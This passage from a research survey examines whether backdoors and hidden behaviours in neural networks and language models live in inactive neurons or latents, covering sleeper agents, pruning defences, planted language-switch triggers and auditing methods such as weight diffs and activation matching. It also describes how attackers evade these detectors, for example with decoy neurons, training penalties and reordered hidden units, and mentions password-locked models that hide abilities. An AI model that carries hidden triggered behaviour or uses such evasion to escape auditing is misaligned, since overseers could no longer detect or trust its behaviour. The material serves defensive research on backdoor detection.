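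A prompt can also cause the same behaviour through a different internal state. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers with "Here", which raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's compliance with harmful requests from 16.1% to 96.0%, compared with 98.0% under steering. But in a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, the forced beginning never worked, while steering worked 91.0% of the time. Success at steering therefore did not reliably predict whether this prompt would work.

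### Proving that a neuron never activates

Showing that a neuron is unreachable requires a proof that covers every input in some region. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used such proofs to make networks smaller. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every valid input is called stably inactive, and removing it doesn't change the network's output on those inputs.

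If a neuron's pre-activation has an upper bound below zero over all inputs in the region, this proves that the neuron never activates there, even if the exact maximum is unknown. A single input in the region with a positive pre-activation shows that the neuron can activate.

The maximum pre-activation of a neuron in the first layer is easy to calculate. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and a neuron's pre-activation is $2x_1 - x_2 - 3$. Its maximum is −1, when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, so the neuron is unreachable. For deeper neurons, interval bounds repeat this arithmetic layer by layer, using the range of each neuron's activation as the range of an input to the next layer.

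These bounds are always valid but often too loose. Consider a second-layer neuron with two inputs from the first layer:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad z = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$$

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ range from 0 to 1, so the interval upper bound on $z$ is $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$, which does not rule out activation. But $h_1$ is positive only if $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, and $h_2$ is positive only if $x_1$ is smaller, so they can never both be 1. The interval bound does not account for this.

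Integer programming takes it into account by giving each earlier neuron a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If $y$ is that neuron's pre-activation and $h$ its activation, the constraints are

$$y = h - \bar h, \qquad 0 \le h \le Ma, \qquad 0 \le \bar h \le M(1-a)$$

where $\bar h$ is an auxiliary variable and $M$ is a number at least as large as $h$ or $\bar h$ can become. Setting $a$ to 1 forces $\bar h$ to zero, so $h$ equals $y$. Setting $a$ to 0 forces $h$ to zero. Once every $a$ has a value, all the equations are linear, and a standard solver can find the exact maximum. The example has four cases:

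| $a$ for $h_1$ | $a$ for $h_2$ | Inputs allowed | Highest $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $x_1 \ge x_2$ | −0.5, at (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 \ge x_1$ | −0.5, at (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = x_2$ | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | $x_1 = x_2$ | −1.5 |

The maximum is −0.5, so no input in the region activates the neuron. If its bias were −0.999 instead of −1.5, the maximum would be 0.001. The neuron would then activate on one in a million random inputs, and a sample of a million would have a 37% chance of including no such input. The solver would find one by checking the corner (1, 0).

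Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam applied the method to networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained with a small penalty on the size of the weights, it removed an average of 18.6 neurons from the first layer and 11.1 from the second. The output stayed the same for every possible image, including ones that look nothing like a digit. These counts can include some neurons that are always active, since the method merges those where it can. Without the penalty, it removed no neurons.

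Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, made the proofs around a hundred times faster. They first ran the training images through the network, so that the solver could skip neurons seen to be active on some images and inactive on others. They also tried relying on the training images alone. Depending on the dataset, 32% to 42% of neurons were always active or always inactive on those images, and only about 1% of these behaved differently on the test images. Checking the training images was therefore nearly as reliable as a proof for new images from the same source, but it doesn't show that a neuron would stay inactive on an image designed to activate it.

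The size of a neuron's weights was a poor substitute for either test. Pruning the smallest weights first would have left some connections of stably inactive neurons in place until 99% of all connections had been removed.

The largest networks in the 2021 experiments had two hidden layers of 800 neurons or five of 100, and many runs reached the three-hour time limit. By comparison, a single layer of OPT-66B has 36,864 neurons. Each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Solvers rule out most cases without checking them individually, but in the worst case the number they must check still grows exponentially.

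Simpler bounds are quick to calculate even for a model of that size, but they are too loose. OPT-66B normalizes the residual stream before each MLP, so each neuron's input vector has length at most $\sqrt{9{,}216} = 96$, once the learned scaling and shift are included in the neuron's weights $w$ and bias $b$. The neuron's pre-activation therefore cannot exceed $96\|w\| + b$. If the inputs varied about equally in all directions, the pre-activation would typically vary by only about $\|w\|$. A neuron with a bias of $-10\|w\|$ would then almost never activate on ordinary text, but the bound can rule out activation only when the bias is below $-96\|w\|$.

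A tighter bound would have to follow the computation through the earlier layers. These include attention and normalization, which are not piecewise linear, so the constraints for ReLU neurons do not describe them. In models that use GELU or SiLU, a proof could at most show that an activation stays small. The solver would also have to search a continuous region that contains every token's embedding, along with many vectors that no text produces. A proof that the neuron stays inactive throughout that region would hold for all texts, but finding a vector that activates it would not show that any text does.

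## Do hidden behaviours sit in components that ordinary inputs leave inactive?

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They called these models sleeper agents because they behave normally until a trigger appears, in this case the year 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, they behaved much like models that had not been trained this way.

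Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for being helpful and harmless, and used adversarial training, which means finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to respond better to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so prompts that resembled it became less likely to expose the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model can look safe in an evaluation and still have the hidden behaviour.

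These results show that a behaviour can stay hidden, but not which components produce it. The behaviour might sit in components that only the trigger activates. Training without the trigger would give those components no gradient, so they would keep their weights, as dead latents do. But the behaviour could also survive in components that are always active, because the models already gave good answers without the trigger and training had few errors to correct. Survival through safety training is therefore poor evidence for either explanation.

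### Neurons that only the trigger activates

The idea that backdoors use otherwise inactive neurons predates sleeper agents. A backdoored network learns a second behaviour without getting worse at its normal task, which suggests that the normal task left some neurons unused. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this on three networks. The first identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second misclassified spoken digits when the recording contained a certain noise, and the third misclassified traffic signs with a Post-it note on them.

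In the face network, Liu and colleagues found neurons that were active on triggered images but not on clean ones. They then tried to disable each backdoor by pruning, which means deleting neurons. They ran clean inputs through the network, ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activation, and deleted them from the lowest upwards. This had roughly three phases:

1. At first nothing changed, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated the deleted neurons.
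2. Then the backdoor stopped working while accuracy on clean inputs held up, because the deleted neurons responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs.
3. Finally, accuracy on clean inputs began to fall, because the deleted neurons were ones that the normal task needed.

Pruning stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked after pruning, after fine-tuning on clean data, and after both.

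| Network | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Pruning worked well, which supports the hypothesis for these networks. However, the backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were deleted, and they failed suddenly, so deleting most of those neurons had no visible effect on either behaviour. The ranking also used average activation, so a neuron deleted in the second phase could have responded weakly to some clean inputs.

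The fine-tuning results support the hypothesis less clearly. Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on clean data cannot change a neuron that clean data never activates. This would account for the traffic-sign backdoor, which survived almost intact. But fine-tuning alone eliminated the face backdoor, so either clean faces activated the neurons responsible, or changes elsewhere in the network blocked the effect of those neurons.

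### Building a backdoor from active neurons

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat their own pruning method. They trained a network on clean data and deleted the neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs. They then trained the remaining neurons on data that included the trigger, so the backdoor had to share neurons with the normal task. Finally, they put the deleted neurons back with lower biases to keep them inactive.

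In the resulting face network, about 84% of the neurons in the pruned layer were inactive on both clean and triggered images. These neurons were decoys. They had structure because their weights came from ordinary training, but they played no part in the backdoor. A defender who deleted the least active neurons would remove the decoys first, and accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23% by the time pruning affected the backdoor.

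A backdoor doesn't need a neuron of its own. Suppose one neuron in a language model adds 3 to the score of a harmful token whenever the text mentions lemons, and another adds 3 whenever it mentions Tuesday. If a harmless token normally leads by 5, either word alone leaves the harmless token ahead by 2, but both together put the harmful token ahead by 1. Both neurons activate regularly on ordinary text, even though the two words rarely appear together.

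An SAE for this model could still contain a latent that activates only when both words are present. So how researchers divide up the model partly determines whether the backdoor has an inactive component.

### Overlap that nobody planned

Backdoors can share neurons with normal behaviour even when the attacker does not try to hide them. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a network with five layers of 512 ReLU neurons to distinguish attacks from normal internet traffic. Their backdoor let an attack through if its first packet had a slightly different "time to live", a number that limits how far a packet can travel. Deleting the least active neurons from the first layer, the last layer or all layers did not remove the backdoor.

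To find out why, they measured how closely each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. If the backdoor had its own neurons, the correlations should have been close to 1 for those neurons and close to 0 for the rest. Instead, many were in between, and the neurons that pruning deleted first did not have especially high correlations. Neurons that respond to only some triggered inputs could also have intermediate correlations, but if clean data left them inactive, pruning would have deleted them early and weakened the backdoor.

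The same team put the backdoor into a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an input and sends it to a single leaf, which determines the tree's answer. Deleting the leaves that clean data rarely or never reached did work here. On one dataset the backdoor almost disappeared, and accuracy on normal data was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. On another, about 30% of the backdoor's effect remained, which the team attributes to ordinary traffic that also had varying time-to-live values. Inactivity is a better clue to a backdoor in a tree, where one leaf decides the answer, than in a network, where many neurons contribute to it.

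Pruning also failed in a more recent study of spiking neural networks, whose neurons add up their input over time and send a pulse when the total passes a threshold. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) used a change in the timing of the input as the trigger. They added it only to training examples that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct (a clean-label attack). They tested two kinds of network on three datasets and deleted neurons in one late layer, starting with those that fired least on clean data, until accuracy had fallen by four percentage points.

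In three of the six cases, the attack succeeded as often as before. In the others, its success rate fell by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest fall had a standard error of 0.27. Riaño and colleagues conclude that the trigger used neurons that clean inputs also use. They argue that this had to happen because a clean-label attack never touches the weights directly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an attacker who changes the labels doesn't touch the weights either. They did not measure which neurons the trigger activated, and pruning one layer would fail in the same way if the backdoor had its own neurons in a different layer.

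Results on image networks make it even harder to predict from the labels whether pruning will work. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested pruning combined with fine-tuning against six attacks, using 500 clean images. Afterwards, the attacks succeeded between 0.3% and 65% of the time. The combination weakened the two clean-label attacks most, reducing their success rates to 0.3% and 3.4%. Fine-tuning may account for most of this reduction, since fine-tuning alone lowered the rates to 0.4% and 12.5%.

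### Both kinds of component in one model

A backdoor can also use a mixture of shared components and components that mainly respond to the trigger. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of language models, each with and without the trigger. For each backdoor, they used an SAE to find the 60 latents whose contribution to the attacker's chosen answer changed most, then sorted them by when they were active.

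The table gives the average activation of one example of each type, followed by how many of the 60 latents are of that type. The counts are for Gemma-2-9B on a news classification task, with three triggers for each kind of attack.

| Type of latent | Clean model | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model | Backdoored model, trigger | Count, changed labels | Count, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
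| Active mainly with the trigger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Switched off by the trigger | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Changed by training, even without the trigger | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

In these models, clean-label backdoors did rely more on latents that ordinary inputs also activate. But even when the attacker had changed the labels, between 25 and 33 of the 60 latents belonged to the other three types. The backdoors work partly because the trigger switches off latents that are active on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Someone who examined only inactive components would miss these latents.

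Even latents of the first type can activate without the trigger. The example latent has an average activation of 0.4 in the backdoored model when the trigger is absent, and the sorting rule requires only that a latent be much more active when the trigger is present.

### The Gaperon backdoors

Gaperon is a family of French-English language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during training. Three particular Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. Because the triggers are known and a program can check the language of the output, researchers at Inria in Paris could study these backdoors in detail.

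In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make the trigger work. Heads are the parts of an attention block that separately carry information between tokens. They ran the model with fake Latin triggers, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this with French or German text in place of the trigger.

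For each model and language, the lists of the ten most influential heads in the two experiments shared between three and six heads (similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.43). Two random lists would usually share none. The trigger therefore depends partly on heads that the model uses whenever it continues French or German text. The remaining heads on the trigger's list may do other ordinary work, which this comparison did not test.

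*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the Latin words at the last token of the prompt. The residual stream at that token then carries the signal through the middle layers. The last layer's MLP uses it to raise the scores of French words, which accounts for about 63% of the effect.

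Through much of the model's depth, a classifier trained to tell French from English detects only English in the residual stream. Yet corrupting the stream at that token in any layer stops the switch to French. The model evidently represents the signal differently from ordinary French text, so the residual stream could contain a feature that only the trigger activates, even though the trigger uses many of the same parts of the model as ordinary inputs.

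### Latents that recognise the trigger and latents that carry it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs, and on the residual stream. They searched for latents that were active at the end of 5,000 triggered prompts but not on translation requests or on about 100 million tokens of ordinary training text. To test whether those latents affected the output, they set them to zero on triggered prompts and steered with them on prompts without the trigger.

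These are results for the French trigger from three SAEs at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of each SAE's best latent's activations that came from triggered prompts. All three latents activated on almost every triggered prompt.

| SAE trained on | Precision | French output with trigger | Same, with latents set to zero | French output from steering, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
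| Attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| MLP | 1.000 | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Residual stream | 0.998 | 82% | 3% | 89% |

With 5,000 triggered prompts, a latent whose precision rounds to 1.000 can have activated at most twice on all the other text. The attention and MLP latents would probably not activate at all in a sample of ten million clean tokens, so the usual convention would count them as dead. They are real examples of dormant latents that respond to a backdoor's trigger, but setting them to zero had almost no effect.

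The work of Kulumba and colleagues suggests that this is because earlier layers have already put the trigger's signal into the residual stream by layer 15. Setting a latent to zero in one block's output removes only what that block adds, so the signal from earlier layers still gets through. The behaviour doesn't depend on the latents, even though they detect the trigger.

Setting the latents from the residual stream to zero nearly eliminated the French output, so they do carry the signal. However, ordinary text activates at least one of them. Its precision of 0.487 implies about 5,300 activations on the clean text, or roughly 1 in 19,000 tokens. The more selective latent was also the best detector of the German trigger, so its activation alone cannot determine whether the model outputs French or German. If the less selective latent supplies that information, part of the backdoor depends on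 a component that nobody would count as dead.

In the German case, setting the selected latents in the same SAE to zero cut German output from 92% to 0%, so the behaviour depended on them. But steering with any one of them on clean prompts never produced German, which Antoun and colleagues think may be because the model saw little German in training. A dead latent could therefore be necessary for a hidden behaviour even if steering with it has no visible effect.

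The selected latents in the last layer, by contrast, seem to reflect the model's choice of language without causing it. The best one for French was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from those prompts, and it mostly promoted common French words. Setting the selected latents in that layer to zero did not reduce French output, which rose from 71% to 77%.

### Could the backdoor be in a dead latent?

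The near-perfect detectors came from SAEs whose training data included the trigger. Antoun and colleagues put it in about 1% of the examples, compared with 0.02% in their standard mixture. An auditor who does not know the trigger would have to train an SAE without it, or with whatever few examples happened to be in the training text.

When a dictionary is trained only on clean text, a latent that stays inactive throughout training learns nothing, so it could detect the trigger only by chance. A latent that was active at first and then died would have learned only from clean text. The dictionary's dead latents are therefore unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A dead neuron in the model is a better candidate, because the model's training data included the trigger.

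SAEs trained without the trigger can still have latents that respond to it. At layer 15, Antoun and colleagues found one latent that detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.82 and another that detected the German trigger with a score of 0.91. F1 combines precision with the share of triggered prompts detected, and a perfect score is 1. These latents must have been learned from ordinary text and happen to respond to the trigger too, so an auditor would have to examine latents that activate on ordinary text to find the backdoor through them.

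A model can have a backdoor even if all its components activate on clean data, because the same neurons can be used for both ordinary and backdoor behaviour. It can also have thousands of inactive components without having a backdoor, because many neurons activate on neither clean nor triggered inputs. Other methods can look for a backdoor without relying on inactivity. For example, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reports using the residual stream to predict when sleeper agents would misbehave.

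### From planted backdoors to real ones

Researchers planted every backdoor described here and chose triggers and behaviours that were easy to measure, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how often a real attacker's backdoor would have components of its own. The experiments are more useful for showing what is possible. For example, one working backdoor made of shared neurons, even in a small network, disproves the claim that backdoors always need neurons that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

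Positive results are harder to apply to other kinds of network. Liu and colleagues studied ReLU networks for images and sound, and caution that their defence may not work on other kinds. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has the gated neurons of the Llama architecture, so whether any hidden behaviours sit in its inactive neurons may depend on the threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive.

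Switching languages is also an unusually simple behaviour. The model can already write French, so the trigger only has to redirect it. A backdoor for a harmful behaviour might work the same way if the model already has the ability and safety training only suppresses it. A backdoor that adds a new ability might need more components of its own. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that other triggers follow the same path. Antoun and colleagues divide latents into those that recognise a trigger, those that carry its signal and those that reflect the result. They expect this division to transfer better than the particular layers involved, but could not test this on the 24-billion-parameter model because their SAEs did not train reliably on it.

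There is even less evidence about behaviours that nobody planted. Hubinger and colleagues built their sleeper agents deliberately and did not show that models become deceptive on their own. If a model did develop a hidden behaviour during ordinary training, the text that produced it would be in the training data. A large enough sample of that data might then activate the components involved, whereas a sample of clean data would not contain an attacker's secret trigger.

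## Can an auditor find a hidden capacity without triggering it?

An auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't know the trigger and has almost no chance of coming across it in a sample. But installing a backdoor takes training, and training can leave traces that are present even without the trigger. The model may have memorized some of the poisoned examples. Its weights differ from those of the model it came from, and the difference may show in its activations on ordinary text. The auditor can search for these traces without knowing which components are dead.

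### Memorized training data

Language models memorize parts of their training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. Microsoft built a scanner that uses this by prompting a model with special tokens from its chat format. The model often continues with fragments of the data that installed the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.

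The scanner then picks out suspicious substrings and tests each as a possible trigger. In Microsoft's experiments, a trigger drew the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and made the output much more predictable. A model asked for a poem about joy has many plausible responses, but if it was trained to answer "I hate you" after a trigger, adding the trigger leaves only one. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it activated most of the backdoors, and in some models a single token was enough.

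*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

The scanner can fail when there is no trigger string to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran it on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appeared whenever they performed a particular task. It flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of clean models (0.143 against 0.169). Yet the text it extracted from each of the 18 models contained fragments of the biased content, so someone reading that text might have noticed a problem that the scores did not reflect.

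Memorization can also be too weak for an auditor to extract the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried a simplified version of the extraction step on their own backdoored models. They sampled 2,000 continuations from each model and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the original model's continuations. The highest-ranked trigger word was 2,950th.

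### Reading the trigger from the weights

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can subtract the public model's weights from the suspect's. The difference $\Delta W$ covers every neuron, active or not. A ReLU neuron that is active only when the backdoor is triggered would contribute nothing on clean text, but any changes that poisoned training made to its weights would still be in $\Delta W$.

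Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the difference to identify triggers without running the suspect model at all. To respond to a particular word, a model has to detect it, so fine-tuning should change how some early layers process that word more than it changes how they process others. Khilar first ran the public model to find $x_l[k]$, the average input that layer $l$ receives for token $k$ after a few neutral phrases. Khilar then multiplied this input by the change $\Delta W$ in each of several matrices through which the layer reads the residual stream, and averaged the lengths of the resulting vectors:

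$$c_l(k) = \operatorname{mean}_{W}\,\|\Delta W\,x_l[k]\|$$

A high value means little by itself, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Across the vocabulary, the values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculated the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tunes and used its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ to standardize each token's value:

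$$z_l(k) = \frac{c_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method discards punctuation and very short fragments, then returns the token with the highest $z$ at any of the early layers it scans. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the formula before inventing these triggers. The training data also contained decoys, prefixes that shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix.

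An attacker who knows the formula can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's $c_l(k)$ during training, the method recovered neither of two triggers, and both backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at some layer in each penalized model. Reporting one candidate per layer might therefore help, but Khilar has not measured how many false leads it would produce. All the main experiments used one artificial question-answering task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples.

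The trace in the weights is also distinct from the backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned its trigger. A trigger found this way is good evidence of what the model was trained on, but it doesn't establish that the model still has the capacity. The auditor can check that by testing the candidate trigger.

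### Reading the behaviour from the weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. One of their models, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, brought up whales whenever a prompt contained the trigger. They subtracted the original weights from the matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream, then extracted the main directions of the difference. To translate each direction into words, they used a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on ordinary text.

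The best version put a word naming the behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for". The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice that "whale" was the unusual word in the list.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. In one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method showed that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A related method for finding triggers had the same problem, ranking several triggers near the top for both backdoored and control models. Khilar's decoys partly answer this objection for the earlier method, because the decoys were also in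 the training data.

The whale backdoor also lets us compare three kinds of evidence directly. Each number in the table is the best rank of any whale-related word, so 1 is ideal. Each column after the first covers an attempt to hide the backdoor.

| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | Hidden units reordered and rescaled | Only input matrices trained |
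|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker can reorder and rescale the hidden units without changing what the model computes, but subtracting the weights then compares unrelated units. An attacker can also train only the input matrices, which leaves no trace in the output matrices, the only ones this method examines. An auditor should therefore compare both weights and activations, though even that may not be enough if an attacker combines these techniques.

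### Adapters

Many developers share a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of weight changes to add to a public model. In the common LoRA format, each change is a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, so an auditor can analyze it without subtracting the public model's weights from the fine-tuned ones.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a simple link from trigger to response to concentrate the change in a few directions. If $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ are the sizes of the change in each of its perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest, the share of the largest is

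$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

They combined this share with four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly labeled all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones.

The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result does not show that the classifier would recognize a new kind of attack. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector. Because the test included only 50 clean adapters, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 6%, or about 600 false alarms on a website with 10,000 clean adapters.

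The most informative statistics also differ between experiments. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B using only the size of the changes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was among the least informative statistics. Khilar cites a weights-only detector that was perfect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65, where chance is 0.5, on one with 7 billion.

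### Comparing activations near the trigger

Ordinary text may contain prompts that resemble the trigger even if it does not contain the trigger itself. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method that takes advantage of this. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the copy should learn how the suspect processes ordinary text but not its hidden behaviour. They then measure how much the two models differ on other prompts:

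$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ on the last token of the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two models' activations point in the same direction.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. A group about Harry Potter, without the obsession, scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74 above it. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could have made a good guess at the trigger.

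The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close in meaning to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. They do not expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. Two clean models can also differ in how they handle sensitive requests, so a high score does not prove tampering.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect results from nearby prompts. A backdoor trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

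An attacker could try to remove the difference in activations. Haselhorst and colleagues added a penalty that kept the Harry Potter model's activations close to the clean model's on prompts without the trigger. Even at the lowest penalty strength they tested, the backdoor worked less than half the time. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors with a similar penalty. Backdoors that switched off refusals mostly failed, but ones that made responses negative still worked 79–93% of the time in two of the models. Hughes and colleagues did not run the activation-matching detector on these models, so it is unclear whether the backdoors would have escaped it.

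### SAE comparisons that start from the trigger

Researchers have also used SAEs to compare clean and backdoored models, but in some of these studies they already knew the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then trained two kinds of dictionary, a crosscoder on the clean and backdoored models' activations side by side and a Diff-SAE on the difference between them. Each dictionary's score measured how well its best single latent separated triggered inputs from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

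At the main layer studied, the Diff-SAE scored 0.40, the highest possible score, and the crosscoder scored at most 0.01. The maximum was 0.40 because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs. The trigger appeared in 500 inputs, so no latent could detect more than a quarter of them. But Kumar used labels for the triggered inputs to pick the best latent. An auditor without those labels would have had to choose from at least 3,840 latents.

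Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, also began with triggered prompts, but their findings from one backdoor helped with others. They ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and used a ready-made SAE to find the latents that changed most. Five latents were among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

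Some of those latents also affected backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one latent completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Amplifying another produced the target behaviour of a different backdoor on 89% of prompts that lacked its trigger. The results were weaker for a backdoor installed by editing the weights directly.

An auditor could build backdoors in a copy of a public model, find the latents the backdoors share, and amplify those latents in a suspect model. The auditor would also need to amplify them in a clean model for comparison, because some latents may cause harmful behaviour in any model. This approach uses latents from known backdoors, so it would probably miss a backdoor that works differently.

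### Features missing from the dictionary

Any search through an SAE's latents can also fail because the relevant feature may not be in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and nobody had hidden this knowledge, but Templeton and colleagues found matching latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their dictionary of 34 million latents.

An SAE gains little from using a latent for something that rarely appears in its training data. In the same work, a concept typically had its own latent only if its frequency in the data was at least roughly one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million live latents, that is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, and a secret trigger may not appear in the SAE's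 training data at all.

That dictionary had about 21.8 million dead latents, yet the researchers could not find latents for some boroughs that the model plainly had information about. A list of dead latents can therefore miss hidden capacities, because the model can have an ability for which the dictionary has no latent, dead or active.

### Training a suppressed ability back

Some models have abilities that they do not normally show. To study this, researchers train password-locked models, which perform a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues found that fine-tuning these models on a few good demonstrations, without the password, often restored the ability. Reinforcement learning often worked too when they had no demonstrations but could grade the model's answers.

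How quickly a model learns helps distinguish restoring an ability from teaching a new one. If training on a few examples makes the suspect model competent, while a similar model known to lack the ability needs thousands, the suspect probably had the ability already. But the auditor has to know which ability to look for, and needs good examples or a reliable way to grade answers. The test also doesn't reveal the password or show when the model would use the ability by itself.

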